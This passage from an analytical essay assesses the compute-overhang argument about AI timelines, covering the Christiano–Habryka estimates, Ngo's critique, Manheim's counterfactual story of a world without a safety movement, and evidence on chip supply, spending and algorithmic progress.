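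Part of the disagreement turned out to be about total AI investment in 2023. Habryka assumed it was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion only 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano accepted that share and estimated that general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI investment did.

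Both figures are small compared with a two-year delay, because both men were imagining the loss of one product in a world that already had GPT-3 and would soon have GPT-4. They also made their estimates before most of that year's surge in chip supply. The surge makes Habryka's worry about investment look more reasonable, but we can't tell from it how soon another chatbot would have set off a similar one.

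### Ngo's reply

Ngo thinks the overhang argument is too convenient because it can excuse speeding up almost anything. Someone who wants to speed up one input to AI can assume that another will hold progress back later. Christiano applied the argument to scaling, to public understanding of what AI can do, and to investment in programs that use language models to carry out tasks. Ngo remembers Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a computing overhang. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have removed the supposed limit on computing power.

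If people concerned about safety find reasons to speed up every input to AI progress, no input will be left to slow it down later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the limiting factor is always whichever input nobody has yet decided to work on.

Defenders of the argument could still say that chips are hard to make. Ngo answers with figures on recent investment. AI accounted for 39 percent of real growth in the US economy in the first nine months of 2025, and capital spending by five technology companies exceeded global investment in oil and natural gas production. He adds that Situational Awareness, an investment fund started by a former OpenAI safety researcher, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. A commenter who has also worked at OpenAI doesn't count the fund as part of the safety community.

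These figures show that spending on hardware can grow very quickly, but they don't settle the whole dispute. Another commenter objected that Ngo had treated the overhang argument as a claim about dates. Its defenders agree that earlier work brings every milestone closer, but they claim that progress beyond a given level of ability will then be slower, because fewer chips will exist when AI reaches that level. People would have more time to study models that are nearly dangerous, even if that time came sooner.

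The commenter applied this to the possibility that AI systems will soon improve their own software very quickly without more chips. Ngo thinks anyone who expects this should regret having hurried toward it. The commenter replied that the process would still be slower with less hardware. But a third participant thought it would probably begin just as investment in hardware was growing fastest, which is about the worst possible time.

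*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) objects more generally that slowing AI directly buys time, while a faster rebound is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger should have to show it. It also grants that someone might prefer smooth progress to a pause followed by a jump. The head of Anthropic's scalable-oversight team, who disagrees with much of Ngo's essay, also thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked" in retrospect.

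### Manheim's world without a safety movement

In 2025 David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote a story about a world in which nobody took the dangers of general intelligence seriously. In that world, Yudkowsky never influenced the founders of AI companies, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Researchers still build AlexNet and invent the Transformer, but the industry buys its chips years later than it did in reality.

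After an early delay, language models would first have appeared as a dull cloud service, somewhat better than GPT-2. Businesses would have used them to answer customers and negotiate prices. Hardly anyone would have trained them on human preferences, because that costs money and customers would have been responsible for what the models wrote. Hobbyists would have been the first to discover that much larger models work far better, and the big companies would have quietly copied them.

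Scaling would then happen very fast. A model as large as GPT-4 would cost a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. By early 2027, companies would be spending billions of dollars on models that run on that year's chips, and would have roughly caught up with forecasts made in the real world. The models would control much of the economy before anyone worried about their goals.

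As Manheim himself says, this is a story, not evidence. It shows that the hardware-limited model is coherent, but its plot includes a change in the chip industry that favors the model. In reality, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, regulators and pandemic shortages lead ASML to license its technology to several other firms, so chip production can expand quickly when demand arrives. The absence of a safety movement gives no reason to expect this licensing. Without the licensing, the late boom would face the same shortage of machines as the real one, probably with fewer chip factories already built.

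Others doubted that the technology would have developed so differently. Manheim answered that they were treating its path as fixed. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. He also pointed out that solar power had languished for a couple of decades when there was little excitement about it.

That example supports his claim that a technology can be neglected for a long time, but it weakens the case for a rapid catch-up, because neglect can also hold back the factories, skills and suppliers that a late starter would need. His claim about safety is more persuasive. If no laboratory had cared about AI risk, there is little reason to think that companies would have studied it sooner, so even a lasting delay might have done little for safety.

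### Spending, chips and algorithms since 2023

The overhang argument requires both that a shortage of chips limits AI and that the supply of chips keeps growing at nearly the same rate when language models are not succeeding, so that a late starter would find a surplus. Events since 2023 suggest that supply would have grown more slowly without that success. The supply of AI chips surged in 2023, right after ChatGPT, and has grown more slowly since. If ChatGPT had come later, much of this growth would probably have come later too.

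Some progress in hardware would have continued during a delay. If chips' performance per dollar rose at its recent rate of 49 percent a year, a fixed budget would buy 1.49² ≈ 2.2 times as much compute after two years. When compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes ln 2.2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.5 years, so cheaper chips would make up about six months of a two-year delay. Six months may be an overestimate, since demand for AI has helped to pay for better chips. One of Ngo's readers, who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing, now thinks that even a four-year delay would have brought little catching up. By the same calculation, cheaper chips would make up about one year of the four.

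Late starters could also have increased their budgets faster. This would have been easy at first, because Google could have paid for a $5 million model and a $100 million one in quick succession, but much harder later. Anthropic's spending commitments of roughly $800 billion depend on customers, investors, power supplies and chip factories, all of which took years to develop. Another reader of Ngo's essay thinks chip makers are already producing as much as current technology allows, regardless of investment. If so, hardware does limit AI today, but if the boom had started two years later, the industry would have been smaller when it reached that limit.

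The evidence on algorithms is more limited. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) covers methods that use more compute when a model answers a question, mainly by training it to reason at length. Tillman thinks these methods have probably sped up progress in general abilities. A single family of ideas can therefore change the pace of progress, which an account based only on hardware leaves out. But such ideas may need large models before they become useful, as Christiano argued about chain-of-thought prompting. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the value of some improvements depends heavily on scale. Researchers who spent two extra years on small models might have had few of these ideas ready when larger models arrived.

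The model in which a delay carries forward fits better, with some catching up in the early years, when large training runs were still cheap. If GPT-3 had come two years later, AI would probably have been 12 to 18 months behind in 2026. The 12-month figure matches Christiano's guess that half of a change in timing lasts, and the 18-month figure assumes that only cheaper chips would have helped AI catch up. Little evidence suggests that the delay would have grown beyond two years. It would have grown only if the late start had permanently reduced the growth rate, and companies with so much to gain would have had strong reasons to speed up once they saw what larger models could do.
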